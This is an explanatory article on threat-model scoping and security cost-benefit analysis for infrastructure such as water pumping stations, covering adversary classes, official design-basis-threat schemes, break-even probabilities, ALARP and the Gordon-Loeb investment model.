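# Threat-model scoping: which adversaries infrastructure must withstand and which it can ignore

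## Threat models and classes of adversary

In threat-model scoping, a part of security engineering, the people responsible for a structure or system decide which attackers it must withstand and which they can ignore. They record the decision in a threat model, which lists the adversaries the design must resist and their means and aims. Governments write threat models for nuclear plants, federal offices and military bases, and engineers write them for software. Most buildings have an unwritten one, since even the person who chose the lock for a garden shed had some idea of who might try to break in.

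A city pumping station shows how much depends on the choice of adversaries. It has a few large electric pumps, a control room, some treatment chemicals and a fence, and when it stops, a whole district can lose its water. Many kinds of people might want to rob or damage it. The ranking of attackers below is illustrative, not a utility's official standard, but costs rise in much the same way for most infrastructure.

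### Seven attackers at one pumping station

Vandals are the lowest tier of adversary. They choose easy targets and leave when a target becomes difficult. A fence, good lighting and solid doors will keep most of them out, and the utility can pay to repair the damage done by the rest.

A thief wants something in particular, such as copper cable, and will put effort into getting it. Resisting a thief takes locks, an alarm and a patrol that arrives before the theft is over. Barriers mostly delay the thief until help arrives, so a door that holds for five minutes is worth little if the police are forty minutes away.

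The fence and the alarm don't stop a disgruntled employee who already has a key, so the utility has to limit what any one person can do alone. It can require a second person's approval for dangerous commands, keep logs that a supervisor reads, close accounts on the day somebody leaves, and fit mechanical limits that prevent any command from wrecking a pump.

Organised criminals plan ahead, hire specialists and can pay an employee for help. They may prefer extortion to theft and lock the utility out of its own computers until the city pays. To withstand them, the station needs stronger barriers, checks on contractors, control computers separate from the office network and a way to run the pumps by hand.

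Terrorist groups differ from other adversaries in their aims as much as in their means. Their members may want deaths and publicity, and some may not plan to escape, so the prospect of arrest deters them less. To withstand them, a water station needs distance from any road where a vehicle could stop, walls that stay up after a blast, continuous monitoring of water quality and armed police close enough to respond. A new station can have all of these at a price, but an old one on a narrow city plot often has no room for the distance from the road.

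A foreign saboteur has training, patience, and a government's money and intelligence reports. No utility can expect to stop every such attack, but it can limit the disruption from a successful one by storing spare pumps and transformers elsewhere, keeping a second station that can take over, and having staff practise restoring the supply.

An army can destroy the station from far away. Protecting against that would mean burying the pumps deep underground or installing air defences. Either would cost many times what the station is worth, and cities leave protection against armies to national defence.

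Each step of the ladder is an adversary class, a group of possible attackers with similar capability, whoever they are. Capability covers the people, skill, money, tools, time and inside access an attacker can bring. Intent is what the attacker is trying to achieve, such as a theft, a blackout or a headline. If the utility designs for every class up to organised criminals, those classes are in scope, meaning the utility intends its design to resist them. Terrorists, saboteurs and armies are out of scope.

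Residual risk is the risk that remains after the utility has installed its chosen protection. It comes from in-scope attackers who succeed despite the protection and from out-of-scope attackers. *The Risk Management Process* (2024), the Interagency Security Committee's standard for civilian US federal buildings, defines risk acceptance as an "explicit or implicit decision" not to act on a risk. By that definition, a utility whose managers never thought about saboteurs has accepted the risk from them as much as one whose board voted to accept it.

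### Floods, accidents and attacks

If the station stands beside a river, it must also survive floods, which are easier to plan for. An engineer can use decades of water-level records to estimate the height that the river has a one per cent chance of reaching in any year, then build a wall above it. Raising the wall does not change how likely the river is to reach that height. An adversary, however, chooses the target, the hour and the weak point, often after studying the defences, so the chance of an attack depends partly on the design.

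The US Department of Defense's *DoD Security Engineering Facilities Planning Manual* (2008), a guide for people who plan military buildings, illustrates this dependence with a scoring system. Planners give each type of attacker a score out of 180 for how likely it is to target an asset. Up to 70 of those points reflect how easily an outsider can reach the asset, how often guards or police are nearby, and how likely an attacker would think success is, none of which has an equivalent in a flood estimate. The Department acknowledges that attacks on its property are too rare to support realistic statistics, so it asks planners for relative scores instead. A rating of 0.6 therefore does not mean a 60 per cent chance of attack.

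Safety concerns harm that nobody intends, such as harm from equipment failure or storms, while security concerns harm that somebody intends. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes the same distinction. Its 2021 guide for governments, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, belongs to a series on "criminal or intentional unauthorized acts".

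The distinction between accidents and attacks affects how to estimate the risk of simultaneous failures. Suppose that each of two pumps is out of order one day in a hundred, for unrelated reasons. Both will be out of order on about one day in ten thousand, which a safety engineer can reasonably call rare. But multiplying the probabilities only works if the failures are independent, and an attacker with access to the pump room can disable both pumps in the same afternoon.

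Official standards often treat accidents and natural hazards separately from deliberate attacks. The Interagency Security Committee leaves earthquakes, fires and storms to construction codes, while noting that many security measures also reduce their effects. The Department of Defense has one standard for accidental explosions of its own munitions and another for terrorist bombs. The two standards may require different levels of protection for the same building. Designers must comply with both, and the stricter one governs where they conflict. Sometimes the aims conflict, as when fire safety calls for a door that anyone can open quickly and security calls for one that keeps intruders out.

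### How official schemes sort attackers

None of the three official schemes described here governs a city's pumping station, but each does in detail what the ladder does roughly. The Department of Defense's scheme is the most explicit. It recognises four categories of aggressor (criminals, protesters, terrorists and subversives) and divides them into ten types by sophistication and aims. It also lists 13 tactics, such as forced entry and contamination of the water supply, and grades most of them by severity. The table shows the highest grade the Department attributes to each type of aggressor for four of these tactics. A dash means the Department does not expect that type to use the tactic.

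| Type of aggressor | Usual aims | Forced entry | Covert entry | Vehicle bomb | Water contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated criminals | Theft | Low | Low | – | – |
| Sophisticated criminals | Theft | High | Low | – | – |
| Organised criminal groups | Theft | Very high | Low | – | – |
| Vandals and activists | Destruction, publicity | Low | Low | – | – |
| Extremist protest groups | Destruction, publicity | Medium | Medium | – | – |
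| Domestic terrorists | Death, destruction, theft, publicity | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| International terrorists | Death, destruction, theft, publicity | High | High | High | Medium |
| State-sponsored terrorists | Death, destruction, theft, publicity | Very high | Very high | Very high | High |
| Saboteurs | Destruction, death | Very high | Very high | – | High |
| Foreign intelligence agents | Theft of information | Low | Very high | – | – |

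An adversary's rank depends on the tactic. At breaking through walls and doors, organised criminals rank level with military saboteurs, while foreign intelligence agents rank with petty thieves because agents want to come and go unnoticed. A single ranking is a reasonable first approximation, but a building that can stop everyone up to a certain rank when they use one tactic may be open to a lower-ranked adversary who uses another.

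To get from the table to a design, planners first identify the assets in a building and how much their loss would matter. They score each type of aggressor against each asset and divide the score by 180 to get a rating. They may drop any aggressor rated 0.5 or less, because the risk of doing so should be acceptable. For the others, the rating determines the grade of attack. Where a tactic has three grades for an aggressor, a rating of 0.6 gives the lowest, 0.8 the middle and 0.92 the highest. This assumes that attackers spend less effort on targets that attract them less, and the Department states that the planning team accepts the risk of being wrong. Finally, the planners take the highest grade for each tactic across all the remaining aggressors. The resulting list is the design basis threat, the written description of the strongest attack that the protection must defeat.

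The procedure leaves out some attacks entirely. The manual covers sabotage in low-intensity conflict but not full-scale wartime assaults by guerrillas or commandos. The Department of Defense omits some tactics because it sees little history or intelligence to suggest them. It also omits airliners and nuclear devices because conventional buildings cannot practically resist them, though it grants that the attack on the World Trade Center is a precedent. More evidence of airliner attacks would therefore not bring them into scope, but new evidence can bring in a tactic that was omitted as unlikely. In 2008 the Department left out remote-controlled aircraft for lack of history, and by 2021 the IAEA was advising governments to consider drones.

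The Interagency Security Committee, which the US government set up after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, first has officials score a federal building on the importance of its mission, its symbolism, its population, its size and the threat to the agencies inside. Five to ten incidents a year with unruly or threatening people, for example, count as a medium threat. The total score puts the building at one of five security levels, each with a baseline of protection from minimum to very high. That baseline is provisional until assessors rate each item on a list of "undesirable events" by threat, vulnerability and consequence, where threat combines an adversary's intention and capability. A building with a medium baseline may face a very high risk of theft and a minimal risk of robbery, so the baseline would protect too little against theft and waste money on robbery. The profiles of the adversaries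 behind these events are in a restricted report, so the public cannot see which attackers federal buildings must withstand.

The IAEA's method starts with intelligence about attackers and describes each adversary by its motivation, intent and capabilities. A government first asks which known adversaries could cause unacceptable radiological harm, then which of those might want to. It must ignore existing guards and fences when it judges capability, because an operator could later remove any measure that the written threat did not justify. It then groups the remaining adversaries into types. Each type must combine attributes that could credibly occur together, rather than the worst traits of several groups. The Department of Defense's method has less protection against that error. It takes the worst case for each tactic separately, so it can produce a building designed for a mixture of attackers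 that no real group resembles, though the planning team may adjust the result.

### Why capability matters more than identity

All three schemes use names like "terrorist" and "criminal", but none relies on them for long. How well a wall resists attack depends on the tools used and the time spent, regardless of who the attacker is. The Department of Defense tells designers that what matters is how an aggressor attacks and with what. It uses aggressor types to select tactics, then drops them from the design criteria. For risk analysis, it groups vandals with criminals and extremist protesters with terrorists, which is reasonable for engineering purposes. The IAEA treats such labels as illustrative. Its model threat description has two columns, armed and unarmed, with rows for numbers, funding, planning skill, tools, computing expertise and willingness to die, but no row for who the attackers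 are. Computer security specialists similarly grade attackers by skill and resources.

Another reason is that intent is hard to observe and can change faster than capability. A group with the people and equipment for an attack but no apparent wish to carry one out may develop that wish within weeks. The IAEA allows governments to exclude a capable adversary for lack of motive, but it therefore urges them to consider how good their information about the motive is, record the reason for the exclusion and reconsider it when new information arrives.

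An attacker's intent still matters because it determines what they will try to damage. But a label can mislead planners when it includes an assumption about intent. The Department of Defense assumes that criminals commonly aim to steal, so it expects theft-oriented tactics from them. A gang that shuts down a pumping station for ransom is after money, but it causes the kind of damage expected from a saboteur. A planner who had classed the gang as "criminals" might have protected the station's copper from theft and left its controls exposed.

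### Insiders

An insider is a person with authorised access to a facility, or to sensitive information about it, who could commit or assist an attack. The ladder placed the disgruntled employee between the thief and the organised criminal, which is misleading because insiders are dangerous for their access, and access can combine with any level of skill and any motive. A control-room operator at the pumping station already has access that a foreign saboteur might need months to gain, while an unhappy cleaner may be able to do little more than a vandal.

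Insiders appear throughout the Department of Defense's list of adversaries. They commit many petty thefts, assist sophisticated criminals, take large payments from organised groups and help foreign intelligence agents. The department gives disgruntled employees no class of their own because, it argues, they either resemble an existing type or do not present a predictable threat. The first reason is sound, but the second is weak, because unpredictable attacks are a reason for standing precautions. The two entry tactics in the department's manual also cover insiders only when they go where they have no permission to be, which leaves out an operator who misuses a console that he or she is allowed to touch.

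The IAEA handles the problem better by treating inside help as an attribute of the attack. Its model threat description covers whether the insider is active or passive, whether they are violent, and what access they have, for instance as a guard, maintenance technician or handler of material. It also separates people who seek a job in order to misuse it from employees who turn against their employer later. Vetting at recruitment may catch the first kind, but it will do nothing about a grievance that begins ten years later. The IAEA also tells governments to consider collusion between insiders and outsiders. A designer therefore needs two versions of each class in scope, one with inside help and one without.

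### The three decisions in every scope

Scoping a threat model means deciding which attacker to resist, which damage to prevent, and with what assurance. Describing a pumping station as "secure against terrorists" identifies the attacker but not the damage prevented or the level of assurance.

The same attacker can require different defences depending on the damage to be prevented. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, keeps two design basis threats, one for sabotage that would release radiation and one for theft of material usable in a weapon. Guards can still stop a thief who is leaving with the material, but they must stop a saboteur before the damage is done. The pumping station could likewise suffer cable theft, a day without water or contaminated water, and a utility may decide to tolerate cable theft while spending heavily to prevent contamination. The Department of Defense advises planners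 to protect particular assets within a building, since that generally costs less than protecting the whole building.

Assurance is the degree of confidence that the protection will work against the chosen attacker. The Department of Defense expresses it for some tactics as the amount of damage a building may suffer, and for others as the probability of defeating the attacker in time. Assurance also depends on how the regulator checks the protection. Under what the IAEA calls a prescriptive approach, the regulator lists the required measures and the operator installs them, sometimes without learning what threat they address. Under a performance-based approach, the regulator gives the operator a description of the attacker, and the operator must design a system that defeats it. An inspector can confirm with a checklist that a fence is there, but only an analysis or a realistic test can show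 whether the fence, alarm and response together are fast enough, and this takes more money and skill from both the regulator and the operator.

With all three decisions made, the pumping station's scope might read (with invented numbers): "The station will keep at least half its normal flow after an attack by up to four outsiders with hand tools and one employee with ordinary access, and the utility will demonstrate this in nine out of ten staged exercises." If the city replaced "at least half its normal flow" with "no contaminated water", the attackers and exercises could stay the same, but much of the budget would move from spare pumps to chemical stores and water-quality sensors.

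## Weighing protection against cost

A utility that knows who might attack its pumping station still has to decide how much to spend on stopping them. Few people dispute proportionality, the principle that the cost of protection should bear a reasonable relation to the risk it removes. To apply it, somebody has to estimate the risk, and security engineers usually do so by multiplying three terms:

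risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The American Water Works Association defines threat, vulnerability and consequence in its risk standard for water systems, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's guide *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2024) repeats the definitions. Threat is the probability that somebody attempts a particular attack in a given year. Vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds. Consequence is the size of the resulting loss to the utility and the community it serves. Multiplying the three gives an expected loss per year, which a manager can compare with the yearly cost of a fence or a guard.

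### The break-even probability

Suppose the utility is considering a barrier around its pump hall. Let p be the probability of an attempt in a year, L the loss from a successful attack and v the attacker's chance of success. Without the barrier, the expected yearly loss is p × L × v. The barrier lowers v by some amount, Δv, so it saves p × L × Δv a year. If it costs C a year, including a share of the construction bill, it is worth buying when p × L × Δv is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L × Δv gives the break-even probability, the yearly chance of attack above which a protective measure is worth its cost:

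p* = C / (L × Δv)

Suppose a barrier costs $200,000 a year and cuts an attacker's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.3, and a successful attack would cost $50 million. The barrier breaks even when the annual probability of an attempt is 200,000 / (50,000,000 × 0.5) = 0.008, or one attempt in 125 years. Managers who expect an attempt every thirty years or so should build the barrier, and those who expect one in a thousand years should spend the money elsewhere. They need a better estimate only if their guess is near one in 125 years.

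The answer is sensitive to the other inputs, though. If the barrier cuts the chance of success only to 0.7, the break-even probability rises to 0.04, or one attempt in 25 years. The answer also depends on whose losses are counted. Perhaps only $2 million of the $50 million would fall on the utility, in repairs and lost revenue, and the rest on households and businesses without water. A utility that counted only its own losses would build the barrier only if it expected an attempt at least once every five years.

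Some analysts use the probability of a successful attack instead of an attempted one, and describe the benefit as a percentage cut in risk. Reducing the chance that an attempt succeeds from 0.8 to 0.3 cuts the risk by 62.5 per cent, so the barrier breaks even if there would be 0.0064 successful attacks a year without it. This agrees with the break-even rate of 0.008 attempted attacks a year, because 80 per cent of those attempts would succeed without the barrier. Mixing the two definitions gives the wrong answer.

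### Default likelihoods for American water utilities

In 2018 Congress required every community water system serving more than 3,300 people to assess its risks from deliberate attacks and natural hazards, and to review the assessment at least every five years. Most utilities don't know how likely an attack is, and no comprehensive record of attacks on water systems exists. Congress therefore told EPA to provide baseline information, and the agency produced default likelihoods from publicly reported incidents.

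| Type of attack | Default yearly likelihood for one system | EPA's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Physical assault on the utility | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | No reported armed assault on a US water system |
| Deliberate contamination of treated water | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | Occasional minor tampering, with no known effect on customers |
| Deliberate contamination of a water source | 0.000001 to 0.00001 | Regular pollution from accidents and dumping, but not from attacks |
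| Theft serious enough to disrupt operations | 0.01 to 0.1 | Anecdotes, since nobody tracks thefts nationally |
| Sabotage, including active shooters | 0.01 to 0.1 | Rare at water systems, with recent cases in other infrastructure |
| Cyberattack | 1 | At least one attempt a year at an average system |

For each of the three rarest types of attack, EPA allows for about one attack every one to ten years among all the country's public water systems. With 100,000 systems, that gives each system an annual likelihood of 0.000001 to 0.00001. EPA calls this conservative, and it is, because the agency knows of no armed assault.

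Less evidence supports the middle range. EPA concedes that nobody can estimate the probability of an active shooter, and assigns the same default as for sabotage because of recent incidents and public concern. A likelihood of 0.01 at each of 100,000 systems would mean about a thousand incidents a year, which is hard to reconcile with EPA's description of sabotage at water systems as rare.

Whether the invented barrier is worth its $200,000 cost depends on these numbers. If the barrier is meant to stop an assault, EPA's higher figure of 0.00001 gives a saving of 0.00001 × $50 million × 0.5, or $250 a year. The loss from an attack would have to reach $40 billion for the saving to match the cost. If the barrier is meant to stop sabotage, the saving is between $250,000 and $2.5 million a year, and the utility should build it.

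But the two categories overlap. EPA defines an assault as a physical attack meant to disable infrastructure or terrorise staff, and sabotage as damaging, disabling or destroying equipment. Four people who break into the pump hall to wreck the pumps fit both definitions, so whether the utility buys the barrier can depend on which label the analyst chooses.

EPA's *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2021) raised the default figure for cyberattacks to 1, and the agency has kept it there. That figure includes attempts of any quality, so the vulnerability term must be the chance that an average attempt causes the loss in question. If one attempt in a thousand would cause a $50 million loss, the expected loss is $50,000 a year. An analyst who used the 0.8 from the pump hall would get $40 million a year.

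EPA describes its defaults as starting points and tells utilities to adjust them for local conditions, such as a hostile former employee or an important customer. It offers no formula for the adjustment because it lacks the data for one. It also warns that many features that discourage attackers, such as visible fences, affect vulnerability too, so a careless analyst can count the same fence twice.

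Wallace, Foster and colleagues, in *Empirical Risk Analysis Methodology for Adversarial Threats against Critical Infrastructure*, reject the whole approach because they think past records, which work for floods, are no basis for estimating the likelihood of an attack. They complain that EPA's earlier default likelihood of one in a million made physical security every utility's lowest priority. By the same reasoning, they write, there isn't enough data to prove that anyone should fit door locks. They would replace the likelihood of an attack with its difficulty, measured by the defences an attacker has to overcome.

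Some of these critics work for security companies, which is a reason to check their argument but not to dismiss it. They are right that an absence of recorded attacks is weak evidence about a rare and deliberate event. Their alternative can help a utility spend a fixed budget well by showing which of two designs is harder to attack. But any design can be made harder to attack, so without some view of how likely an attack is, a manager can't judge whether the next $200,000 is worth spending.

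### Break-even analysis of counter-terrorism spending

An analyst who distrusts every estimate of likelihood can still calculate the break-even probability and ask whether it is believable. US government agencies often do this for security rules. RAND, a research organisation, did so in 2007 for a rule on travel documents at land borders, because the data could not support a full cost-benefit analysis. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) describes a similar analysis of a proposed programme to secure sales of ammonium nitrate. The Department of Homeland Security calculated how often an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing would have to happen for the programme to be worth its cost.

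In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied the same method to the increase in American domestic counter-terrorism spending after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they put at $75 billion a year. They assumed that older measures and a more watchful public had removed half of the risk, and that the new spending had removed a further 45 per cent. If each attack cost $100 million, about what they thought the failed Times Square car bomb of 2010 might have cost, the spending would break even at $75 billion / ($100 million × 0.45), or 1,667 attacks a year, which is more than four a day.

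For the new spending to be justified, 1,667 attacks would have to succeed each year if there were no countermeasures. The spending would stop 45 per cent of them, or 750. Mueller and Stewart wrote in 2011 that the measures would have to stop all 1,667, but they distinguished the two numbers correctly three years later. Even the lower number doesn't justify the spending, since 750 attacks a year is about two a day.

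The required number falls for larger attacks. The spending would break even at 33 attacks a year like the London bombings of 2005, at slightly less than one a year on the scale of 11 September, which they price at $200 billion, or at one nuclear explosion in central Manhattan every thirty years. They reply that anyone who fears a nuclear attack should spend money on preventing nuclear terrorism rather than on general protection.

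Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, judged the FBI more favourably. Its counter-terrorism work cost about $3 billion a year. If that work removed 90 per cent of the risk, it would justify its cost if an attack like 11 September would otherwise occur once every sixty years. They leave readers to judge whether that is plausible. They also think that hardened cockpit doors and armed pilots are probably worth their cost, while air marshals and body scanners together cost nearly as much as the FBI's programme and seem to add little. In *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, they considered cutting the air marshals' budget by three quarters, to $300 million, and doubling the budget for armed pilots to $44 million. The same method can therefore justify some measures even when it shows that total spending is too high.

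Protecting ordinary buildings does badly under this test. *Terror, Security, and Money* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) concludes that a successful attack on a typical office building would have to be a thousand times more likely than it is now for protective measures to be worth buying. One of the book's estimates of the current likelihood uses the 2009 median premium for terrorism cover, which was $9,541 on a $303 million property. Mueller and Stewart infer from this a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. They treat that figure as cautious, but it may be too low because the US government had agreed to bear part of insurers' terrorism losses, so insurers could charge less than the full risk warranted.

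Critics have mostly attacked their view of the threat. Mueller had argued for years that Americans exaggerate terrorism. In Cato Unbound's *I'd Rather Err on the Side of the Believers* (2006), a former inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security replied that the country didn't take it seriously enough. Eller and Gerber's *Contemplating the Role of Precision and Range in Homeland Security Policy Analysis* (2010) found critical limitations in the framework of an earlier article by Mueller on protecting potential targets, and Mueller replied. Both exchanges came before the 1,667 figure. Anyone who agrees with the inspector general would still have to explain where hundreds of attacks a year would come from.

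Deterrence is a more serious difficulty, because the break-even figure is the number of attacks that would happen without the protection, but the historical record comes from years when the protection existed. A low count could mean that there are few terrorists or that the protection deterred them. *Benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism*, from CREATE, a research centre on terrorism risk, describes a framework that counts deterrence as a separate benefit, alongside lower vulnerability and smaller losses.

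Mueller and Stewart answer that there were few plots in the months after 11 September, before most of the new measures were working, and that a determined attacker deterred from one target could easily find another. The first reply is good evidence, though it covers a short period. With the second, they partly concede the point, because if attackers move, a measure may protect one building by shifting the risk to its neighbour, and the formula for a single building leaves out that added risk.

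They also consider whether the government has secretly stopped large plots. They count 54 disclosed cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States in the twelve years after 2001, with 19 deaths, and doubt that the authorities would have publicised only the small ones. A Washington Post reporter asked officials for examples of undisclosed plots, even in general terms, and received none.

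The figures for risk reduction are assumptions, not measurements, and Mueller and Stewart changed theirs from 45 per cent to 50 per cent in the later article. But they chose generous values, and even a perfect programme would justify its cost only if there would otherwise be 750 attacks a year, each causing $100 million in losses. Valuing deaths from terrorism at twice the usual rate, as a study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed, would at most halve that number. Their conclusion about total spending is therefore strong for small and medium attacks but weaker for nuclear ones, where the loss is so large that a small disagreement about probability changes the answer.

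The National Academies add that none of these calculations show who gains and who pays. A programme can break even nationally while one group bears the cost and another receives the protection.

### "As low as reasonably practicable"

British safety law sets a stricter standard than break-even. Owners of dangerous workplaces must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from Edwards v National Coal Board, a personal injury case decided by the Court of Appeal in 1949. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that the Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the failure had not been reasonably practicable.

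The court held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could decline a measure only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice". *ALARP "at a glance"*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, quotes this wording.

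In plain cost-benefit analysis, a measure that costs $1.10 for every dollar of benefit fails. Under the British rule, the owner must usually adopt it, because $1.10 isn't grossly more than a dollar. In the pump hall example, the utility would have to build the barrier even if an attempt were somewhat less likely than one in 125 years. How much less depends on the meaning of "gross", which HSE (2025) does not define, though it says the disproportion must always be gross. If "gross" meant a cost more than three times the benefit, a figure invented for illustration, the break-even probability would fall from 0.008 to about 0.0027, or one attempt in 375 years.

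The margin also varies. As HSE notes, the judges in Edwards added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. An owner facing a serious danger to many people would therefore have to accept costs further out of proportion to the benefits than one facing a minor danger. In plain cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, a dollar of cost always weighs the same as a dollar of benefit.

The burden of proof may matter more than the margin. An economist who can't estimate the chance of an attack has no result to report, and a utility could take that as permission to do nothing. But under Edwards, an owner who wants to omit a measure has to show that the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk. That is hard to show without useful statistics on the attack, unless the measure is very expensive or would barely help.

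HSE still uses cost-benefit analysis to inform the decision. It compares the benefits with the net sacrifice, which is the sacrifice minus anything the owner gains. If the pump hall barrier also prevented $40,000 of cable theft a year, the net sacrifice would be $160,000. HSE also wants the effort put into the analysis to be proportionate, so a decision about a handrail doesn't justify a long study.

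*Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, published in the British health and safety magazine SHP, criticises the rule because HSE relies on a civil claim older than the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which now governs most criminal cases on health and safety. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance. The judgment also concerned a mine roof, so applying it to saboteurs, who can choose when to attack, takes the rule beyond the case that produced it. The reasoning still suits infrastructure, because the people at risk often have no say in how much the owner spends.

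### How much to spend in total

Break-even analysis helps an organisation decide whether to adopt a single measure. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published a computer-security model of how much an organisation should spend in total on protecting a set of information. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) sets out the original version, in which the chance of an attack, the loss and the initial vulnerability, v, are fixed. The organisation chooses how much to spend, z, and a function S(z, v) gives the attacker's remaining chance of success.

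With no spending, S equals the initial vulnerability v. Each extra dollar lowers S, but by less than the dollar before. In the notation used for the pump hall, the organisation should choose the z that maximises p × L × (v − S) − z. It should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb examined two families of functions that relate the probability of a breach, S, to the amount spent on protection, z. The first is S = v / (αz + 1)^β and the second is S = v^(αz + 1), where v is the probability of a breach with no spending, and α and β describe how much protection a dollar buys. For both, they proved that the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss without protection.

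An invented example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose an unprotected computer system has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and every $200,000 of yearly spending halves the attacker's chance of success, as in the second family. The first $200,000 saves $500,000 and the second saves $250,000, but a third would save only $125,000, less than it costs. The best amount to spend is about $359,000 a year, which leaves about $289,000 a year of expected loss that isn't worth removing.

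If protection were much cheaper, so that $20,000 halved the chance, the organisation would be nearly safe after spending about $102,000 and should stop there. If it took $1 million to halve the chance, the first dollar would save only about 69 cents, so the organisation should spend nothing. The best amount to spend peaks at $368,000, when the cost of halving the chance is between these two figures.

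If spending z on protection multiplies the attacker's chance of success by e^(−kz), and the expected loss without protection is E, the best z is ln(kE)/k whenever kE is greater than 1. That spending is a fraction ln(kE)/(kE) of E, which is never more than 1/e.

In the second family, each reduction in vulnerability becomes extremely expensive as vulnerability approaches certainty, so *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012) finds that the best spending can be zero for very vulnerable systems as well as for very safe ones. That result depends on the chosen function, though, and real systems are often weak because nobody has made a cheap repair. EPA observes that reported attacks on water systems often exploit a failure to take basic precautions.

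The 37 per cent limit assumes that protection increases smoothly with spending, so it isn't a general rule for security budgets, though people sometimes quote it as one. Many physical measures work only when complete; half a barrier would cost less but keep nobody out. Suppose an attempt on the pump hall has a yearly likelihood of 0.01. The expected loss without the barrier is 0.01 × 0.8 × $50 million, or $400,000. The barrier saves $250,000 a year and costs $200,000, so the utility should buy it, even though the cost is 50 per cent of the expected loss.

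Gordon and Loeb's proof of an upper limit on security spending holds for the functions they chose, but a different function can give a different limit. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) traces the question of whether any upper limit exists to a 2006 paper by Jan Willemson, and *SECAdvisor* (2023) reports a published counterexample to the limit.

The limit also fails when the attacker responds to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who weighs costs and gains as the defender does, and finds that the defender's best budget may be as high as the entire potential loss. The Gordon–Loeb figure was too low across a wide range of initial vulnerabilities. The best budget could also jump from nothing to everything after a small change in vulnerability, whereas Gordon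 and Loeb's formula gives a smooth curve.

The model makes other simplifications that matter for infrastructure. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) notes that it covers a single period and a single asset, counts only financial benefits, and ignores connections between systems. A water utility spends on protection over decades, and its failure can close hospitals whose losses don't appear in its accounts.

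Gordon and several colleagues later extended the model to losses that fall on other people. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* reports their finding that counting those losses raises the best level of spending by at most 37 per cent of the expected value of those losses. Suppose an attack on a utility's computers has an expected cost of $1 million a year to the utility and $9 million to its customers. If the model's assumptions hold, a utility that counts only its own losses would never spend more than about $368,000 a year, while the best level for the utility and its customers together could be as high as $3.7 million.

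## Attackers who respond to the defence

The break-even formula treats the yearly chance of an attack as fixed, but attackers who meet a new barrier may give up, wait, try another method or choose another target. Attacker substitution is a switch to another target or method after the defender hardens the first, and it can make a barrier worth much less than the formula suggests.

Suppose a successful attack on a city's main pumping station would cost $10 million, and one on a smaller station would cost $6 million. An attacker can see how well each is protected and will strike only the one where the expected damage is greater. At first, an attack on either station has a 0.8 chance of success, so the expected loss is $8 million at the main station and $4.8 million at the small one, and the attacker chooses the main station. The city then hardens the main station, cutting the chance of success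 there to 0.3. The attacker switches to the small station, so the expected loss falls to $4.8 million. An analyst who assumed that the attacker would still strike the main station would underestimate the loss at $3 million.

The hardening therefore saves $3.2 million per attempted attack instead of $5 million. If it costs $200,000 a year, the break-even probability is 0.0625, or one attempt in 16 years, rather than the one in 25 the analyst would have calculated. The city has also bought more protection than it can use at the main station. Reducing the chance of a successful attack there to 0.48 would have lowered the expected loss to $4.8 million, and reducing it further achieves nothing while the small station stays as it is.

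If a different company owns each station, substitution also distorts their incentives. The main station's expected loss falls from $8 million to nothing, while the small station's rises from nothing to $4.8 million. The main station's owner would therefore pay for a change worth $8 million to itself but only $3.2 million to the city. In the extended Gordon–Loeb model, owners who ignore other people's losses spend too little on security, but they may spend too much when attackers can move between targets.

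When an attacker can switch targets, the benefit of defending one depends on how much less damage the attacker can do at the next. Bier and Gutfraind (2019), in *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience*, illustrate this with estimates of property losses from terrorism in ten American urban areas: $413 million for New York, $115 million for Chicago, $57 million for San Francisco and less for the others. They assume one attack, perfect protection for any defended city and an attacker who sees which cities are defended. Protecting New York sends the attacker to Chicago and cuts the loss by $298 million. In their second example, ten hypothetical targets have similar values, the top three being 719, 712 and 705. Protecting the most valuable one reduces the loss by only 7, or about one per cent.

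Defence is sometimes worth more against a deliberate attacker than against a random hazard. For the ten cities, Bier and Gutfraind find that defence preserves far more value against an attacker who seeks the greatest damage, because the defender knows where to spend first. With the ten similar targets, it preserves more against the random hazard. They treat each city's expected yearly loss from many possible attacks as the value of a single asset, so the calculation doesn't show how much guarding New York would save.

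### The dispute over attack probabilities

Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that this formula can misdirect spending on protection against terrorists. His examples came from a framework that the US Department of Homeland Security used for infrastructure. One of his objections is that the formula ignores correlations between its three terms, and that this omission can reverse the ranking of two targets.

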